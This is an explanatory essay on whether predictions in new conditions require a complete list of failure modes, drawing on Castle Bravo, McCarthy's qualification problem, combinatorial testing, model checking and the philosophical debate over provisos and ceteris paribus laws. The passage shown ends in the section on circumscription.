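# Must a theory list every way a system can fail before it can be trusted in new situations?

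## What does it mean for a theory to cover a system's failures?

People often apply a theory where nobody has tested it. An engineer uses formulas that worked for short bridges to design a longer one, and a pharmacologist works out a first human dose from results in rats. Whether such a step deserves trust depends partly on how the theory deals with possible failures. One broad view is that nobody should rely on a theory in new conditions unless it accounts for every way the system might fail. The other is that a modest set of assumptions is enough, provided each of them has support. Philosophers of science, safety engineers, statisticians, computer security researchers and, more recently, people who disagree about AI have all argued over some version of this question.

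### The Castle Bravo test

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, is a useful first case because its best-known error fits either way of thinking and the usual explanation of that error now looks mistaken.

A military and scientific task force set off the device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons) and is still the largest American nuclear explosion. The yield was about two to three times what the designers at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives their forecast as 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6, while Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, put the yield at roughly twice the expected value.

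The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers wanted lithium-6 because a neutron that strikes it can produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. They expected lithium-7 to be "essentially inert", according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work. But the fast neutrons from fusion can break up lithium-7 too, and one of the fragments is tritium. On this account, the extra tritium increased the yield.

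One can describe that mistake equally well as a gap in the designers' list of reactions that mattered or as a single false assumption, that lithium-7 does nothing. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they lead to different advice. The first implies that the designers should have searched harder for reactions, though it is unclear how they would have known when to stop. The second implies that they should have checked the assumption, which somebody could have done in a laboratory without detonating a bomb.

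Physicists did check the reaction, but a few months too late. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, found that the first reported observation of tritium from lithium-7 by this route appeared in a paper dated 1 March 1954, the day of the test. The paper gave a cross section, a measure of how readily a reaction happens, of 50 millibarns for one part of the reaction. By July a Los Alamos physicist had estimated 325 millibarns, give or take 75, mostly from measurements that already existed. Late in the year a direct measurement gave about 300, and the modern value is 302. To measure it directly, physicists bombarded a lithium sample with a known quantity of neutrons of known energy, drew off the tritium, and counted its radioactive decays. Bates and Chadwick add that physicists already knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 that they should have expected the reaction.

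Lithium-7 could fairly be called "inert" when struck by slow neutrons, but not inside a hydrogen bomb. With neutrons below about 3 million electronvolts, only lithium-6 produces tritium. At 14 million, the energy of neutrons released when deuterium fuses with tritium, lithium-7 produces about ten times as much as lithium-6. It is less clear how firmly the designers believed lithium-7 was inert. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) told a reader that, as he understood it, they had been unsure how well lithium-7 would burn, and that "ignored" could not be the right word.

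More seriously, the lithium story is probably wrong. When Bates and Chadwick's colleagues recalculated Bravo with modern Los Alamos codes, they found that reactions on lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A physicist at Lawrence Livermore, the other American weapons design laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. The paper omits the details of these calculations, so outsiders cannot check them, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story repeated from book to book. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations of state (the relations between pressure, density and temperature in the bomb's materials). They doubt that anyone will ever fully know what went wrong.

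If they are right, the lithium assumption combined a false claim, that fast neutrons make no tritium from lithium-7, with a roughly true one, that lithium-7 would add little to the bomb's yield. A laboratory measurement in 1953 would have corrected the false claim but left the yield forecast about as wrong as before.

### Theories, assumptions and failure modes

A theory here is a set of claims from which someone can predict what a system will do under stated conditions. It includes more than general laws. The Bravo designers' theory, for example, included nuclear physics, a table of measured cross sections, data on materials, and whatever shortcuts they needed to finish the computation. An assumption is a claim that someone relies on to make the prediction without proving it.

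A failure mode is one distinct way in which a system can stop doing what it is supposed to do, or what somebody predicted it would do. The failure space is the set of all a system's failure modes, known and unknown. Enumeration means listing them, either one at a time or class by class. Anyone who makes a prediction from such a list also needs a closure assumption, which is that no failure mode missing from the list makes a difference to the prediction. This assumption can be true of a short list, if the missing modes happen not to matter, and false of a very long one.

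Extrapolation means applying a theory outside the conditions in which people have tested it. The tested conditions are the source, and the new ones are the target. For the claim that lithium-7 is inert, the source was experiments with slower neutrons and the target was a burning mass of fusion fuel.

Even engineers use "failure" in more than one sense. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a philosophical study of how engineers use the concept, traces one ambiguity back to the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which has one law about a house that falls down and another about a boat that is not watertight. The house has failed materially, while the boat may be in perfect condition and still fail in its function. Del Frate also describes a study of car seat belts in which the investigators wrote that push-buttons had failed while still functioning, apparently without noticing the conflict. Whether a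 failure space contains a given event can therefore depend on which notion of failure its author had in mind, and two careful people can draw up different lists for the same machine.

### Failed systems and failed predictions

The failure of a system and the failure of a prediction about it can come apart. Bravo's yield forecast failed, but the device was a triumph by its builders' standards. As Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history of the test for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, tell it, the result instantly made other designs obsolete. One of those was already assembled at the test site, and the scientific leaders cancelled its shot. Later in the same series, the results of a Livermore test convinced them that another device, also ready to fire, would not work as intended, and they cancelled that one too. There the theory predicted that the system would fail. (Nobody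 fired the device, so nobody found out.)

A theory covers a system's failures if the system could not do anything that contradicts the theory's predictions. A theory can therefore predict failures well without making the system any safer, and a system can be dependable even if nobody has a good theory of it.

That depends on the kind of prediction. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, while a guarantee is a claim that some stated outcome will not happen. The Bravo team used both. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave a most probable yield and a maximum possible yield, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the probable yield and people against the maximum. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had earlier set the distances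 for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers' upper limit allowed for 15 megatons, so the forecast was wrong but the limit held. Wellerstein instead gives 6 megatons as the maximum predicted yield. Kunkle and Ristvet's account is more credible because it relies on the message itself.

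But an upper limit on the yield did not keep people safe. Under a second guarantee, the task force was to fire only on the understanding that "no health hazard" to populated islands would follow. Fallout then overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. That guarantee was based on extrapolation from an earlier test, Mike, a 10.4-megaton explosion in November 1952. Before Mike, scientists had considered exotic possibilities, including a tsunami from an undersea landslide and a cooling of the whole Earth by dust. Neither occurred, and the task force measured puzzlingly little fallout. Most of the debris seemed to have dispersed into the upper atmosphere, and the planners of the 1954 series concluded that they could fire without evacuating the nearby atolls. But the wind had carried Mike's fallout over open sea, and Wellerstein notes that the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands.

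On the night before Bravo, the commanders considered whether low-altitude winds might carry fallout to Rongelap, an inhabited atoll that later had to be evacuated along with two others. They used the most pessimistic wind speed in the forecast and judged that the debris would not get there, and Kunkle and Ristvet think they were right about those winds. The fallout came instead from the top of the cloud, because debris in the stratosphere came down unexpectedly soon. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached Rongelap even at the expected yield, since a 7-megaton shot later in the series made a stratospheric cloud of about the same size. The commanders had dealt properly with the failure mode on their list, and the yield had stayed under its ceiling, but fallout still reached Rongelap because an assumption about the stratosphere was false.

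### Three standards

There are at least three possible standards for what a theory should provide before anyone relies on it in a case like this.

The strictest standard is a *complete list*: the theory must name every failure mode. For Bravo's yield, that would include every reaction in the fuel, every error in the materials data, and every computational shortcut that might cause an error. A theory that met this standard would make its closure assumption true by leaving nothing out, but its users would still need some reason to believe the list was complete.

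A looser standard is *complete classes*. The theory need not name each failure mode, but each must belong to some class that the theory deals with as a whole. "Errors in nuclear data" is a class that would have included the lithium-7 reaction before anyone had observed it. Naming the class is easy, but to deal with it, the designers would have needed a limit on how far all such errors together could shift the yield. That limit would not have covered a mistake in the equations of state, which belongs to a different class, so this standard also needs a closure assumption, namely that no class is missing.

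The third standard, *supported assumptions*, requires that the assumptions from which the prediction follows be true of the case at hand, and that there be evidence for them. It does not require a catalogue of failures. Both truth and evidence are necessary, because a user has no reason to rely on an assumption that is true only by luck, and an assumption with evidence behind it can still be false in the new case. This happened with the fallout from Mike, where the measurements were real but came from the wrong places. One worry is that "nothing else interferes" may have to be among the assumptions. The philosopher Carl Hempel called conditions of this kind, which usually go unstated, provisos.

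The standards also affect forecasts and guarantees differently. A forecaster can leave out a rare failure mode and still be right nearly every time. Someone who guarantees that no islander will come to harm needs a stronger reason to leave it out, because the guarantee is meant to cover rare cases.

### The two sides

Those who ask for completeness have a simple argument that is hard to fault logically. A prediction follows from a set of premises only if nothing outside them changes the result, and evidence for the premises, however good, is not evidence about what lies outside them. A longer list does not reduce the harm that an omission can do. If an analyst covers 999 of a thousand failure modes, and the remaining one occurs and is serious enough, the prediction is wrong. A person who cannot rule out omissions therefore cannot say how wrong the prediction might be. New conditions make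 the problem worse. Del Frate remarks that a new mode of failure appears the moment a new technology is introduced, so the list is least complete where people most want to extrapolate. Bravo fits this view well, since seventy years later experts still cannot say for certain what the forecast left out.

The reply is that no successful science has ever had a complete list. Astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries without being able to list everything that might disturb the Moon. A standard that every theory fails cannot distinguish good theories from bad ones, and anyone who applied it consistently would have to give up even the predictions that work. If Bravo's designers had a cross section for lithium-7 at all, it was wrong by a factor of more than six, and they made another error that nobody has identified. They were still right that a solid-fuel bomb would work, the first time their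 country tried one, because that conclusion depended on fewer things than the exact yield did. On this view, someone who distrusts a prediction should say which of its assumptions is false, or at least which one lacks support, because something may be missing from any prediction, including the correct ones.

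## Why can a list of possible failures not be finished?

Asking for a complete list of failure modes is fair only if somebody could write one. Nobody knows how to do that for most systems, even something as simple as a rowing boat.

### The rowing boat and the potato

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted programs to reason with common-sense knowledge written as sentences of logic (*Circumscription*, 1980). Such a program needs a rule for when an action will work. For example, a rowing boat will get someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still be able to think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

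McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. He makes no mistake in logic, because nothing in the puzzle as stated rules out any of these possibilities.

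McCarthy argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of a sea monster, so they can't be ruling it out as improbable. Assigning a probability to each possible obstacle would also require a list of all the obstacles, which nobody can finish.

The argument shows that someone can always extend the list. It does not show that the additions matter, and people do cross rivers in rowing boats. One might therefore keep the serious conditions and drop the silly ones. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, explains why that does not quite work, with an example he credits to McCarthy. A potato in a car's tailpipe will stop the engine from starting, yet no driver checks for one. Thielscher thinks drivers are right not to, since nobody can check everything, and somebody could block the pipe while the driver was walking round to the door.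 But a theory of cars that left out blocked tailpipes altogether would still predict that the engine will start after the driver has watched someone push a potato in. Making "no potato" a strict requirement would be no better, because the driver would then have to inspect the pipe before every journey. The theory has to include the condition in a form that lets the driver take it for granted until there is some sign of trouble. (McCarthy's own remedy, a rule he named circumscription, does roughly this.)

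In another of Thielscher's examples, the car is in a neighbourhood where somebody is known to put potatoes in tailpipes, so a driver ought to check the tailpipe. This matters for extrapolation because people learn which conditions they can ignore in the source, but some of those conditions may be common in the target.

### Thirty parts, a billion states

Suppose a machine has 30 parts, each part either works or has failed, and nothing else can go wrong. An engineer writes down what happens when each part fails on its own, which makes 30 entries. But parts can fail in any combination, so even this simple machine has 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible states. The engineer has covered 31 of them, including the one in which everything works. There are 435 ways for exactly two parts to fail and 4,060 ways for exactly three. Testing one state per second would take 34 years, and adding a 31st part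 would double the time.

The engineer also cannot work out joint failures by adding up the single ones. If a plant has two cooling pumps and either is enough, the entry for each pump will read "no effect, the other pump takes over". Both entries are correct, but the plant overheats if both pumps fail.

This difficulty differs from McCarthy's, because a billion states is a finite number and most of them may be of no interest. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions have to coincide before real software fails. If the control software in a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, that fault needs two conditions. They drew on an earlier review of American medical device recalls, in which 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Tests of every pair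 of settings could have detected 97 percent of those flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. Among reported failures of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, none needed more than six.

If no failure needs more than three conditions, a tester only has to try every combination of three, and each test tries many of these at once because it gives every setting a value. Kuhn's lecture slides, *Combinatorial Testing*, describe a system with 34 on-off switches, which has 17 billion possible configurations. Only 33 well-chosen tests are needed to cover every combination of any three switches, and 85 to cover every combination of any four.

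The saving is smaller for broken parts than for switches. Tests of this kind would have about half the parts broken each time, and a machine in that condition fails whatever the three parts of interest are doing. So the engineer would have to examine small groups of failures separately. There are 4,525 groups of up to three parts, which would be tedious but possible to check.

So an assumption about how many conditions interact can replace nearly all of the list, if the assumption is true. Kuhn and colleagues say that nobody can know the necessary number in advance. Their evidence also comes from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. The review covered 342 recalls, and more than two-thirds of the reports were too vague to use. The obscure failures may well be the complicated ones. The method is also less suited to failures that depend on the order of events, such as when the Mars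 Pathfinder spacecraft's software locked up. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, recommends testing combinations of four to six settings but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

New conditions can also cause failures that tests under the old conditions would miss. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost when its software failed on a numerical conversion. This required only a horizontal velocity greater than that of the earlier Ariane 4. A tester could have tried every combination of the velocities that Ariane 4 reached without finding the fault, because the value that triggered it was outside that range.

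### Theories that nobody had thought of

People list possible failures using a theory of how the system works, and that theory may be wrong in a way nobody has imagined. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. They often accept a theory by elimination, believing the one candidate left after they find evidence against the others. This is reliable only if the true theory, or something close to it, was among the candidates. Stanford calls this difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives, and one of his main cases, in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity.

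Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply, and collect in the reproductive cells, then direct growth in the offspring. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow lost limbs, and why a trait can disappear for generations and then return. On this view, the parent's body produces the features of the child's body. Darwin did not see that there was a serious alternative, in which parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, as in modern genetics. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, he failed to grasp the strength of this alternative even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a version of it.

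A believer in pangenesis who tried to list the ways heredity can go wrong might have included gemmules getting lost in the blood or failing to multiply. However long the list became, it could not have included a copying error in DNA.

The best-known reply comes from the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, and Ruhmkorff (2011) sets it out and develops it in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin failed to think of the alternative, but biology as a whole did not take very long to find it. A large scientific community with plenty of time may exhaust the plausible options even if each of its members is bad at this. Stanford answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that modern science has become more conservative. Darwin was a gentleman amateur who could pursue whatever he liked, while scientists now depend on their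 colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments higher than ones of unorthodox treatments, although the evidence in both was equally strong. The experiment is decent evidence that science is conservative today, but much weaker evidence that it has become more so since the 1860s, because nobody ran the experiment then.

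Ruhmkorff has another objection that seems to me harder to answer. Stanford's detailed cases are theories that scientists later replaced, so each was bound to have an alternative that somebody had missed. To estimate how often theories have unknown alternatives, one would also need theories with no alternative left to find, and nobody can identify those. Even if scientists are bad at spotting alternatives, Ruhmkorff argues, it doesn't follow that there is always one to spot.

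Novick and Scholl point out that most biologists never accepted pangenesis. Critics such as the English writer George Henry Lewes and the Italian botanist Federico Delpino granted or disputed its power to explain, but both complained that nobody had independent evidence that gemmules existed. They could see this weakness without having thought of genetics, because people can check what supports a theory's assumptions without knowing the alternatives.

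Stanford's cases still show that failing to think of another possibility is poor evidence that none exists. He thinks the danger of missing one is greatest in what he calls remote domains, where things are too small, too slow or too far away to observe directly. A machine that people have designed is usually less remote, so the case for complete lists is strongest for such machines.

### Complete lists inside a model

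The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has a complete list of states. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each state with three digits, which give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Each of the first two digits can take four values and the last can take two, so there are 32 possible states, and in 20 of them the missionaries are safe. A reader can check all of them by hand and confirm that the solution McCarthy prints, which takes eleven crossings, uses only safe states.

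Model checking applies the same idea to computer hardware and software. In their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it as using an algorithm to determine whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a formal specification. An engineer represents the design as a finite set of states, with arrows for the steps between them. The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time, such as "two programs never use the printer at once". The algorithm searches the states and, if the requirement fails, produces a counterexample, a run of steps that leads to the violation.

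A computer could also check every joint state of the 30-part machine. At a million states per second, it would get through the billion states in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than 36,000 years to check the states of a 60-part machine one at a time, but for a system of moderate size, nobody has to assume anything about how many faults interact.

The search covers only the model. Amarel's version of the puzzle cannot include a bridge because no combination of three digits stands for one. McCarthy remarked that the only sure way to silence his inventive dunce might be to write Amarel's model out in English, which he thought would be cheating. Model checkers also leave things out on purpose. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Clarke recalled noticing with Emerson that the part of a program that stops two processes from interfering with each other often does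 not depend on the data they exchange. They could therefore ignore the data and search a small number of states. This is sensible if the data make no difference, but a search that ignores the data cannot confirm that.

Likewise, if some of the 30 parts are valves that can stick half open, the two-state model has no state for that. Giving every part a third state raises the total number of combinations from about a billion to about 206 trillion. A proof about the original billion is still valid, but it doesn't cover a plant with a half-open valve. Model checking therefore makes the list complete only by assuming that the model matches the machine and leaves out none of its possible states.

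Sorting failures by their effects can also produce a complete list. Nobody can list everything that might stop water from flowing through a pipe, since the causes include ice, a closed valve, a seized pump and any object someone might drop in. But any flow that differs from the intended rate must be lower or higher, so "no flow", "too little flow", "too much flow" and "reverse flow" cover every case. Engineers base some of their hazard lists on this idea. Thielscher's formal model of the car does something similar on a small scale, with one fact for a potato in the tailpipe and another for a clogged tailpipe. A list of causes would need a new entry for a rag or a lump of snow, but "clogged" already includes both.

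A list of effects is useful because a safeguard can often respond to an effect even when nobody knows the cause. An alarm that sounds when the flow stops will work for a blockage that no engineer imagined. Castle Bravo's safety distances depended on the size of the explosion, not its cause. But the list is complete only for the quantity its author chose. A pipe can carry the right amount of water at the wrong temperature, or the right amount of the wrong liquid. Similarly, Bravo's limit on yield did not limit the fallout.

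The simplest way to complete a list of possible failures is to add "anything else". McCarthy pointed out that, taken literally, the statement that a tool will work unless something prevents it "conveys no information", because it amounts to saying that the tool will work unless it doesn't. He did think the statement had some practical use as a hint to go ahead and plan to use the tool. Thielscher has a similar category for a car that will not start even after the driver has ruled out every cause she can imagine. He calls such failures miraculous, and his theory assumes that they do not happen unless one is observed. Because of this category, no failure to start can contradict the theory, but the driver still doesn't know how often to expect a miraculous failure or where to look for the cause.

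## How can a few assumptions stand in for an endless list?

People more often assume in a single sentence that nothing else will interfere than add "anything else" to a list of failures. Carl Hempel wrote the best-known account of such assumptions, and philosophers still disagree about when these assumptions have a definite meaning.

### Two magnets on threads

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, began with a prediction about a bar magnet broken in two. According to the theory of magnetism, each piece is a magnet with two poles. If the pieces hang close together at the same height, on long thin threads, they should turn until they lie in a straight line.

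The pieces may not do so. A strong magnetic field from another source could turn them parallel to each other, and a strong air current would also spoil the result. If she broke the magnet at a high temperature, the pieces may have lost their magnetism. None of this contradicts the theory of magnetism, which doesn't cover air currents. The prediction follows only if we add the premise that nothing turns the pieces except the magnetic forces between them. Hempel calls such premises provisos.

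Hempel objected to the idea of avoiding provisos by stating predictions as probabilities. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed something similar for rules that hold "unless there are disturbing factors". Hempel replied that the theory of magnetism contains no such probabilities, because how often air currents disturb hanging magnets is outside its scope. A physicist could count the draughts in her own laboratory, but she would learn little from that about hanging magnets on the deck of a ship, and she would need a new count for every new place.

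A proviso is the assumption that "in the case at hand", as Hempel put it, nothing affects the outcome except what the predictor has taken into account. It is therefore a closure assumption about one application of a theory. Hempel distinguished it from the rule that people should use all the evidence they have. A proviso's truth depends on the physical situation, whatever the predictor knows about it, so a physicist can follow that rule perfectly and still be wrong about the proviso if there is an electric cable behind the wall that she had no reason to suspect.

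### One sentence for every other force

Hempel's next case was the solar system. To predict where a planet will go, an astronomer uses Newton's law of gravitation to work out how strongly each other body pulls on it. She adds the pulls together, taking account of their directions. Then she uses Newton's second law, *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration), to find how the planet's motion will change.

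The last step has a gap. The *f* in the second law stands for the total force, but the astronomer has added up only gravity. She needs a proviso that nothing else pushes or pulls the planet. This has to exclude friction, electric and magnetic forces, the pressure of light and, as Hempel added, "any telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". She seems to need a list after all, including things physics has no words for.

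Hempel found a way round this, for which he thanked the philosopher Michael Friedman. Take two stars that orbit each other. The proviso can be written as an equation:

total force on each star = gravitational force on it from the other star

Any additional force that changed the total would make this equation false, even if nobody had thought of it. Additional forces that cancelled out would leave the equation true, but they would not affect the motion either. So one equation excludes an endless number of possible disturbances.

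The equation can stand in for the list because, in Newton's theory, anything that changes a star's motion must do so by changing the total force on it. We can therefore exclude all the causes through that one quantity, without listing them. But this relies on the second law. If something could change a star's motion without exerting a force, the equation could be true and the prediction still wrong.

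Hempel also pointed out that the astronomer needs another proviso once she puts in numbers: that she has counted every relevant influence in the total. The equation can be written for any pair of bodies, but it isn't true of every pair. Sunlight pushes the Earth away from the Sun with less than a ten-trillionth of the force of the Sun's gravity. For a grain of dust a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre across, the two forces can be about equal. An astronomer who assumed that only gravity acts would therefore get an almost exact answer for the Earth but a badly wrong one for the dust.

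### False or empty

Many scientific laws don't contain a convenient quantity like total force. The philosopher Marc Lange used the law of thermal expansion as an example. When a metal bar of length *L*₀ warms by an amount Δ*T*, its length increases by

Δ*L* = *k* × *L*₀ × Δ*T*

where *k* is a constant for that metal. For example, a one-metre steel bar that warms by 100 degrees Celsius grows by about 1.2 millimetres.

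But the bar may not grow by that much if someone is hammering on one end, so the law as stated is false. One could add "unless someone is hammering on the end", but a rigid casing would also restrict the bar, and gentle hammering might only slide it along a slippery surface. Such corrections seem endless. Adding "unless something interferes" would cover every case, but the law then seems as uninformative as McCarthy's example of a tool that will work unless something prevents it. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, presented this as a dilemma in which the law is false without a proviso and empty with an open-ended one. Philosophers call laws with such clauses *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

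Lange thought that this dilemma lay behind Hempel's paper. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that he had misread it. They distinguish a qualification that a law needs to be true from a condition that must hold before someone can apply a true law in a particular way. Hempel's provisos are of the second kind. When a magnet on a fridge door holds up a paper clip, the Earth still pulls on the clip just as Newton's law of gravitation requires. Someone who predicted that the clip would fall was wrong about which forces were present, so the law needs no exception for magnets.

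On this reading the conditions are also finite. Hempel's equation is one sentence, and Earman and Roberts add that physicists could state explicitly in their theory what kinds of force exist. They treat the metal bar the same way. Physicists who use the expansion law assume that the bar is under no external stress. They could say so, which would cover both the hammer and the casing, and Earman and Roberts think it is just lazy to write "other things being equal" instead.

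Whether this saves the law of gravitation depends on which force the law describes. If it gives the total force between two bodies, it is false whenever both carry an electric charge. Earman and Roberts take it to give only the gravitational part. Lange had already objected that this reading makes the controversial assumption that the parts of a force are real things. He later added an argument from electric fields. The energy of a field is proportional to the square of its strength. If two charges each produce a field of strength 1 in the same direction, the combined field has strength 2 and energy proportional to 4, but the energies of the two fields taken separately would add up to only 1 + 1 = 2. Lange concludes that the energy can't belong to the parts separately. This is a reasonable argument about what exists, but it makes little difference to prediction, since an astronomer gets the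 same total force either way. Lange himself holds that a law about a single influence needs no clause excluding the others.

Earman and Roberts think the dilemma is real outside fundamental physics. Economists say that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up, but it may not if there is a natural disaster, buyers behave irrationally, or sellers haven't noticed the extra demand. Hempel could exclude every disturbance at once because his theory had the word "force". No combination of economists' words, such as "price" and "supply", seems to cover everything that could upset a market, because many of the causes are not economic. Psychology has the same problem. People who want something usually take steps to get it, but some physical events in the brain could prevent this, and those events may not correspond to any belief or desire a psychologist would describe.

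Earman and Roberts do not conclude that these sciences are second-rate. They think social scientists often test something more definite than a *ceteris paribus* law, such as a correlation in one population with certain other factors held constant. For example, they cite a study of political activity among farm workers between 1948 and 1970 that allowed for factors such as how close the workers were to progressive urban parties. Such a claim needs no open-ended clause, but it covers only that population. Anyone who applies the result to another country or decade has to assume that nothing relevant is different there, and that assumption is again an open-ended clause.

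They also allow for laws that are not strictly true but come very close. The second law of thermodynamics, that disorder in a closed system never decreases, has exceptions. Some are visible through a cheap microscope, in the jittering of tiny particles in water. But physicists can calculate from the behaviour of molecules that larger exceptions are extremely unlikely, so "nearly always" has a definite meaning here. Earman and Roberts doubt that economists or psychologists can yet give the phrase such a meaning.

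### Agreement without a list

Lange answered the dilemma by denying that an open-ended clause is empty. People who use the expansion law already know that hammering matters and roughly what else would. Lange argued that no rule can include complete instructions for applying it, because those instructions would need instructions too. Scientists can make do with a shared understanding of what counts as a disturbance, provided they can explain it when somebody disagrees.

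Earman and Roberts worried that if nobody in such a community has to say in advance what counts as interference, scientists might quietly change their minds about it whenever a prediction fails, and never have to give up a law. Astrologers do much the same when they say that the time of birth determines personality, other things being equal, and that only a trained astrologer can tell when other things are equal.

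Lange replied with an example from chemistry. Under the law of definite proportions, a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Water, for instance, has about eight grams of oxygen to every gram of hydrogen. Ruby and polyoxyethylene are exceptions. In ruby, chromium atoms replace some aluminium atoms at random, and the amount of chromium per gram of oxygen can differ by a factor of five between samples. Polyoxyethylene consists of long chains of repeated units with different groups at the ends, so its proportions depend on chain length.

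Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, suggested that a chemist could state the law with the clause "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that". She could then work out that the mineral olivine is an exception, because magnesium and iron atoms replace each other in it much as aluminium and chromium do in ruby. She doesn't need olivine on a list. Nor would it help much to name the two classes and write "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer". Lange points out that DNA lacks definite proportions for similar reasons, although strictly speaking he counts it as neither. (Many chemists do call DNA a polymer, which rather supports his view that explicit terms need interpretation too.)

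He concedes that nothing guarantees scientists will use an open-ended clause honestly, but says dishonest scientists could also reinterpret a law without one. He requires that people be able to justify calling something a disturbance without first checking whether the prediction came true. He imagines a man who says he can run a four-minute mile except on a muddy track, with a hurt leg, or something like that. The man then fails on a dry track in good health and explains that the race was on the third Sunday in March, an excuse nobody could have inferred from his examples.

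This is a good answer for olivine, because a chemist can examine its structure before she weighs anything. It also rules out another proposal, by the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, that an exception is acceptable if the fact that explains it also explains something else. Earman and Roberts noticed that, under this proposal, "other things being equal, spherical objects conduct electricity" would be a law. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains both this and some of its other properties. So every exception would be acceptable, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. On Lange's account, there would be no shared understanding of such a law to appeal to.

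But successful scientists haven't always met Lange's requirement. Hempel describes how Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft disagreed over the charge of the electron. Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny drops of oil and found that they were all whole-number multiples of one smallest charge. Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and often got much smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that some of the oil had evaporated, or that the battery had run down. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such problems and still got his odd results, which nobody has fully explained.

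The historian Gerald Holton found several sets of odd results in Millikan's laboratory notebooks as well. Millikan had left them out of his publications, sometimes without even guessing what had gone wrong. So he, too, blamed a disturbance because the result was wrong, and yet he was right about the electron. The evidence for that was that other researchers could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, while Millikan's ideas worked in quite different applications, rather than any excuse he made. Hempel warned that blaming unspecified disturbances could not be a general policy, because a theory protected in this way would predict nothing.

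Lange also claims, more importantly for extrapolation, that scientists need to know only the disturbances that are common and large enough to matter for their purposes. When they discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a given temperature, they didn't know that the size of the molecules makes a difference, or that the molecules attract one another. They could ignore both at the pressures they used. But at room temperature and a thousand atmospheres, nitrogen takes up roughly twice the volume that Boyle's law predicts. Someone who had learned what counts as a disturbance from experiments at ordinary pressures would not have learned about this one.

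Lange accepts that a field may have too many important disturbances for this approach to work. Ecologists have proposed that the number of species on an island is *S* = *cA*ᶻ, where *A* is the island's area and *c* and *z* are constants for a particular group of species and islands. If *z* is 0.3, an island with ten times the area has about twice as many species. A small island close to the mainland may have more species than a large one far away, and ecologists know to allow for that. But many other influences may matter as much, such as currents, storms, and which predators got there first. Lange says it is an open question whether ecologists can find laws here or will have to study the islands case by case.

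### Circumscription

McCarthy could not rely on a computer program to share a chemist's sense of which things are alike, so he proposed a rule called circumscription. Under this rule, the program assumes that the only things of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the stated facts. In the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, it assumes that there is no bridge, because none appears in the puzzle. It likewise assumes that nothing is wrong with the boat.

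The formula is

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". P(x) means that x is an obstacle, something that stops the boat from crossing. A stands for the stated facts about obstacles, and Φ stands for any proposed complete list of obstacles. A(Φ) means that those facts would all still be true if the obstacles were exactly the things on the list. The formula means that if a list fits all the stated facts and contains only real obstacles, then it contains every obstacle.

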